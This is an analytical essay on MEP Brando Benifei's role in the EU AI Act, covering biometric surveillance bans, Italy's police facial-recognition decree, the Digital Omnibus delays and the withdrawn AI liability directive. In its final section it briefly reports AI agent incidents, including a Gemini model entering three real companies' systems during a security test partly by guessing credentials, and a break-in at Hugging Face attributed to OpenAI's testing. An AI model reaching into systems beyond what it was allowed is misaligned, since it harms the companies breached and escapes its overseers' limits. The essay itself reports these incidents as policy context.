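Amnesty International condemned the December deal. Mher Hakobyan, its adviser on AI, said the three institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" and that the Parliament had given in to the governments. He said safeguards could not make live facial recognition acceptable, citing Amnesty's research in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. He also criticised the deal for not banning the export of systems that would be illegal in the EU.

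Some of the Parliament's own negotiators were unhappy too. In January 2024 Table.Media reported that Svenja Hahn, the liberal shadow rapporteur, opposed the agreed text on biometric recognition in public spaces.

Benifei answered in March that the Parliament had to accept some uses to get an agreement. He granted that abuses were always possible but said that they would be easy to recognise and that the courts could stop them. That safeguard works best against a search that breaks the rules, and does less for a person who stays away from a demonstration because they cannot tell whether the cameras are scanning faces or whether anyone authorised it. Benifei's own argument about democratic participation is therefore closer to Amnesty's position than to his defence of the compromise. He can fairly say, however, that the realistic alternative in December 2023 may have been no law at all, and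 so no new limits on police.

Benifei's 2025 essay is firmer than his 2024 interview. He describes the ban as a political line that "we could not cross" and writes that the Parliament firmly rejected the wide exceptions that some governments wanted. He says the bans had to form a minimum core that allowed no derogation. He mentions that the hardest discussions were about how to define the exceptions and safeguards, which implies that some exist. But the interview is the better source on this point, because in it he freely admitted that the Parliament gave up its total ban, which the essay never says.

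### The bans in force and the dispute with Italy

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. Organisations may be complying, but the reason may equally be the scattered enforcement that the same analysis describes, with several authorities in a country each responsible for particular bans.

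The Next Web's *Worrying loophole in Italy’s facial recognition ban points to the EU’s future* (2022) reported that the moratorium on facial recognition Italy introduced in November 2022 exempted crime-fighting and judicial investigations. When Eunews asked Benifei in March 2024 whether the Italian government might still pursue facial recognition in public places, he replied, "It could try, but it couldn't do it". He said that Piantedosi's experiments would have to stop, and that Italy had been among the governments that resisted the Act most.

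Two years later the government drafted a decree on police use of AI. Magenta (2026) describes its two main provisions in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*. Article 8 allowed live identification in exceptional cases with a prosecutor's authorisation. Article 10 allowed police to collect biometric data from people passing through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and to store it for seven days in case a crime occurred.

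The government argued that collection and recognition were separate steps, and that police would analyse the data only after an offence. The data protection authority wanted this stated explicitly in the text and found the definition of the places too broad. At the end of July a Commission spokesperson said that the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements and that this was "a clear prohibition". Government sources replied that Italy would continue to respect the AI Act, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026).

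Benifei said that the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data, "contrary to the spirit of European legislation", and announced an urgent question to the Commission. He may have deliberately appealed to the law's spirit, because the AI Act's ban on live identification does not clearly cover footage that police analyse days later. Article 5 of the Act also forbids building facial recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of CCTV footage, but it is debatable whether that covers police recording with their own cameras. Article 10 of the decree used the gap he had pointed out in 2022 for recorded footage.

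The government approved the decree on 4 August with extra safeguards. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archives, and deletion of images after seven days. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* reports that the prosecutor authorises live identification for up to fifteen days at a time and must specify the area and the persons sought. Police must delete data collected without authorisation unless they obtained it lawfully "on another legal basis". The approved text did not define this exception, even though the data protection authority had asked for limits.

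The new rules took effect on 30 September 2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Benifei was right that the AI Act would prevent Italy from scanning crowds at will. But in the version approved in August, the heading of Article 8 of the new rules describes live identification as "for the purposes of prevention", the use he had said the Act would never allow.

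## Defending the Act after its adoption, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products, but both dates were later changed. In the meantime, Benifei defended the law against the charge that it would hold European companies back, while the Commission dropped a planned companion law on liability and then proposed changes to the Act itself.

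### Would the Act hold Europe back?

Benifei gave his fullest answer to the claim that the Act caused Europe's lag in AI in a 2024 interview with Publyon. He said the Act cannot be the cause because Europe was already behind the United States and China, and he blamed investment, research and access to data instead. In his view, whether the Act now makes things better or worse depends on what Europe does about supercomputers, its divided capital markets and its industrial policy. He argued that the Act itself helps by building trust, because people who trust AI will use it more, and this could also create the political will to invest.

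Benifei is right that the gap came before the Act, which answers anyone who blames the Act for it. This doesn't show that the Act won't widen the gap, and he doesn't claim otherwise. His example of American spending is a poor one, though, because the Inflation Reduction Act, which he says the EU cannot compete with, mainly subsidises clean energy.

The argument from trust is weaker. Benifei offers no evidence that regulation raises uptake, and researchers disagree about the Act's effects. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, cites Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who think the Act could increase public trust and give companies the legal clarity to innovate with confidence. It also cites Luca Holst and colleagues, who find that some transparency requirements may affect innovation and want the law to define "transparency". Even if trust does raise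 uptake, a European bank that becomes more willing to buy AI may buy it from an American company.

Benifei expects foreign companies to stay in the European market, as they did after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Some large non-EU companies had said they were holding products back because the rules were unclear. Alfieri reports in *European rules an added value also for companies* that Benifei instead attributed this to a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. The distinction is fair, but a company deciding whether to launch in Europe has to comply with both laws.

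In his article *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, Benifei argues that the case against regulation is popular because it is easy to make. He says people look at two or three very successful companies and overlook the accidents and violations of users' rights in the same unregulated market. This is a good reason to consider the harms of having no rules, but it doesn't establish whether the benefits of the Act's particular rules outweigh their drawbacks.

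His critics have better evidence on cost. The Commission originally estimated that compliance and administration would cost a company €10,000 at most, but Niestadt reports that the Commission later accepted that several of its estimates might be too low. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act, describes the burden as "heavier than expected" and attributes this to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Even a company willing to comply could be unsure what an inspector would accept.

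Benifei responded in 2024 that most companies with high-risk systems could assess themselves. This saves them the cost of an outside assessor, but self-assessment is hardest when nobody has written the standard. He also told Baccini that sandboxes would let new companies enter the market without immediately meeting every rule, but sandboxes are mainly for testing, so they offer less relief than this suggests. He recognised that start-ups would also need money, and proposed economic incentives for companies that complied early. He told Publyon that he had so far seen "only promises" of support for AI from the Italian government.

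### A directive on AI at work

Benifei also thinks the Act leaves work unfinished, and in the March 2024 interview with Baccini he proposed a directive on AI in the workplace. A directive sets goals that each country writes into its own law, which suits employment policy because the EU has limited powers there. He wanted stricter duties to involve unions and employers' organisations in bargaining and in decisions about safety and compulsory training. The Parliament's special committee on AI had recommended such a directive in 2022, and Benifei expected the Commission to take it up in the first half of its 2024–2029 term.

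Benifei overstated what workers had already gained. He listed the high-risk classification of AI at work among the things that "were not in the original text", but the Commission's 2021 proposal already classed AI for recruitment and staff management as high-risk. He also said that all workers would have to know when an AI system was in use, but Article 26 of the Act requires employers to inform staff and their representatives only about high-risk systems. In June 2023 the Parliament also wanted employers to consult the representatives, but negotiators dropped that duty in the trilogues, and its removal is a better argument for a directive than the ones Benifei gave.

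### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to complement the AI Act, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. The Act sets duties for companies, and the directive would have helped people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. A claimant in a fault-based case normally has to prove that someone was at fault and that this caused the harm, which is difficult when only the developer can inspect the system. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases it could also have presumed that the company's fault led to the harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

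In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was also part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

Benifei called the Commission's decision to scrap AI liability rules "disappointing", according to *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap AI liability rules* (2025), a news report reposted on a blog. Marc Angel, a Luxembourg member of the S&D group, spoke for him in his absence. Benifei argued that common rules would have created a level playing field and given consumers clarity. He added that the pressure came from "global allies", presumably the United States, as well as from industry.

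That spring he and Axel Voss asked the Commission to update the directive and include it in the digital simplification package due at the end of the year, as Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive* reports. The request was awkward because the Commission had dropped the directive partly to simplify regulation, but a single European rule can be simpler for a company than 27 national ones.

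The Parliament was divided. On 20 May 2025 its Internal Market committee, one of the two that had led on the AI Act, rejected the Commission's proposed AI liability directive by 32 votes to 15. The committee's reasons appear in the title of Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. In December the Legal Affairs committee decided not to challenge the proposal's withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

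### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its simplification package, which contained no liability rules. One part, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act, mainly to delay the high-risk duties.

The Commission based its case largely on missing standards. European standards bodies turn a legal requirement such as "appropriate human oversight" into technical steps, and a company that follows a harmonised standard can presume it meets the requirement. The standards for high-risk AI were not ready, and several countries had not set up their authorities. The Commission proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, with a final deadline for each group of systems.

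Laura Caroli, who had advised Benifei during the negotiations, pointed out the same day that the standards are voluntary, so the Act could legally apply without them (Caroli, 2025, *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*). She considered the governments' delays a more serious problem because the Act could not work without national authorities. She also thought the movable date gave companies that wanted more time a perverse incentive to slow the standards down. The Parliament and the Council both replaced the movable date with fixed ones, as the tech industry association CCIA had also asked.

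| Subject | AI Act, 2024 | Commission, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses | From 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | From 2 August 2026 | Six more months for systems already on sale | Systems already on sale: by 2 December 2026 |
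| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | AI Act and machinery law | No change | Machinery law only |
| "Nudification" systems | No specific ban | No ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The Parliament's rapporteurs for this work were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, Benifei's co-chair on the AI working group. Benifei did not lead it. The plenary adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, the European Parliament announced. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, which the Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). On 16 June the plenary approved the result by 423 votes to 57, with abstentions rising to 174, according to the European Parliament. The law took effect on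 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the original deadline.

Benifei opposed the withdrawal of the liability directive. In spring 2025 he was willing to use a simplification package to bring it back, so he did not reject simplification in principle. Caroli writes that the S&D group, the liberals and the Greens reacted strongly to leaked drafts of the omnibus, but their reaction does not show what Benifei thought of the delay or how he voted on it.

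### A CV-screening tool before and after the new date

Under the original timetable, a company that first sold a tool for ranking job applications in November 2027 would have had to meet the requirements on training data, documentation, logs and human oversight. Under the new one it doesn't have to, and it may never have to, because the Act is not retroactive. In Soares (2026), *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Caroli gives hiring software as an example and says such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless somebody substantially alters it.

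If the company waits until January 2028, the requirements apply from the first sale. Two people who apply for similar jobs in 2029 could therefore have quite different protection, depending on when each employer's software first went on sale. Discrimination and data protection law would cover both. If the employer is a public authority, even the older tool must comply by the end of 2030.

The original Act had the same gap for systems sold before August 2026, and the omnibus extended it by sixteen months. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, warned Soares that companies now had a reason to release their riskiest products early. The number of tools that escape the rules will depend on what the authorities count as a significant change, since companies often update recruitment software.

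### What else changed

Kokalari presented the law as "pressing the pause button", while McNamara stressed that it preserved the Act's structure. Both descriptions are fair. The requirements for most high-risk systems are unchanged, but machinery now has to meet only its own safety law, which must protect health and safety as well as the Act does. In March the Parliament had wanted lighter duties for many more products, including medical devices and toys. Caroli had warned Soares that a chatbot in a doll might tell a child to do something harmful, and that nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until toy law had rules for AI. The final law exempts only machinery, but also lets the Commission limit duplicated requirements for other products if their own laws give equivalent protection.

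The omnibus also reopened an issue the Parliament's team had fought over in 2023. The Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. According to Caroli, the Commission tried until January 2024 to make this permission an additional legal basis under data protection law, and the Parliament kept that wording out. The new preamble calls the permission a "legal basis" and extends it to developers and users of any AI system or model, where strictly necessary. There is a good argument for this, because a city that scores permit applications can hardly tell whether it disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. Caroli worries that developers of every kind of AI may now collect data that EU law used to keep from them.

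The nudification ban made the Act stricter. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. A provider breaks the law by selling a system for this purpose, or by selling one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its maker never advertised such a use. Users are liable only if they set out to make the material. Soares reports that Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier of CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, found a problem with consent in the earlier drafts. A provider has to find out whether the person in a picture has consented, and checking that can itself invade people's privacy.

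### Too much or too little

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save companies up to €429.5 million a year, which is less than one euro for each EU resident. More than half of this would have come from ending the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The final law kept a softer version of that duty, so the actual saving is probably smaller. Softening the duty also moved the law away from the compulsory training that Benifei wanted for workers.

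Industry supported the delay but found the rest disappointing. The federation DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI omnibus* (2026), called the other amendments modest and asked for a separate, faster law on the dates. Caroli, who had wanted the same, thought a combined law would force the Parliament to rush difficult questions. She also doubted that most of the changes would make compliance much easier. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the high-risk requirements excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels only gained time.

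Civil society groups thought the proposal went too far. Niestadt records that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". They and the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and to the Commission's plan to end a registration requirement. Under the 2024 Act, a provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules still has to enter it in a public database. Caroli could not see why supplying nine basic pieces of information was so hard, and without the entry an authority might never learn that a company had exempted itself. The Parliament and the Council both restored a simplified version of the requirement in their positions.

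The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". Caroli rightly disputes this. Standards do take time, but who may process data on ethnicity and whether employers must train their staff are political decisions, and the Parliament and the governments had bargained over them in 2023.

### Liability again, after the incidents with AI agents

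By autumn 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents at Anthropic had made the liability question harder to postpone. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, partly by guessing credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Benifei renewed his call for liability rules in the October podcast with Jahangir. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) summarises his argument that a fine under the AI Act may punish a company but doesn't compensate the victim. The victim still has to prove fault and causation, which is harder when an AI system makes decisions autonomously.

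The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the problem. The Commission could fine OpenAI if it found a breach of the Act, but Hugging Face would get none of the money. To recover its losses, it would have to sue under national law and show what OpenAI had done wrong, using evidence that OpenAI holds. The Commission points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which national law must reflect from 9 December 2026. That directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but only individuals can claim under it, and only for products that a company has put on the market or into service. It offers little to a company harmed by someone else's test, so Benifei is right that there is a gap.

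The 2022 liability proposal would have closed only part of the gap. Its rule on disclosing evidence applied to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model in an internal test would probably not count as high-risk. This may be why Benifei and Voss had asked for an updated directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, now wants a law that expressly covers testing and development.

The plenary debated the issue on 22 October, and von der Leyen's majority split. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the S&D group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kokalari accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a different planet and said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook, though Stanciuc notes that parts of it are not yet in force. Many of those parts are the high-risk duties that Kokalari's omnibus had postponed. The split was not strictly along party lines, because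 Voss, from Kokalari's group, proposed liability requirements and international inspections of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the 2022 directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council". Any new proposal would need approval from the same governments.
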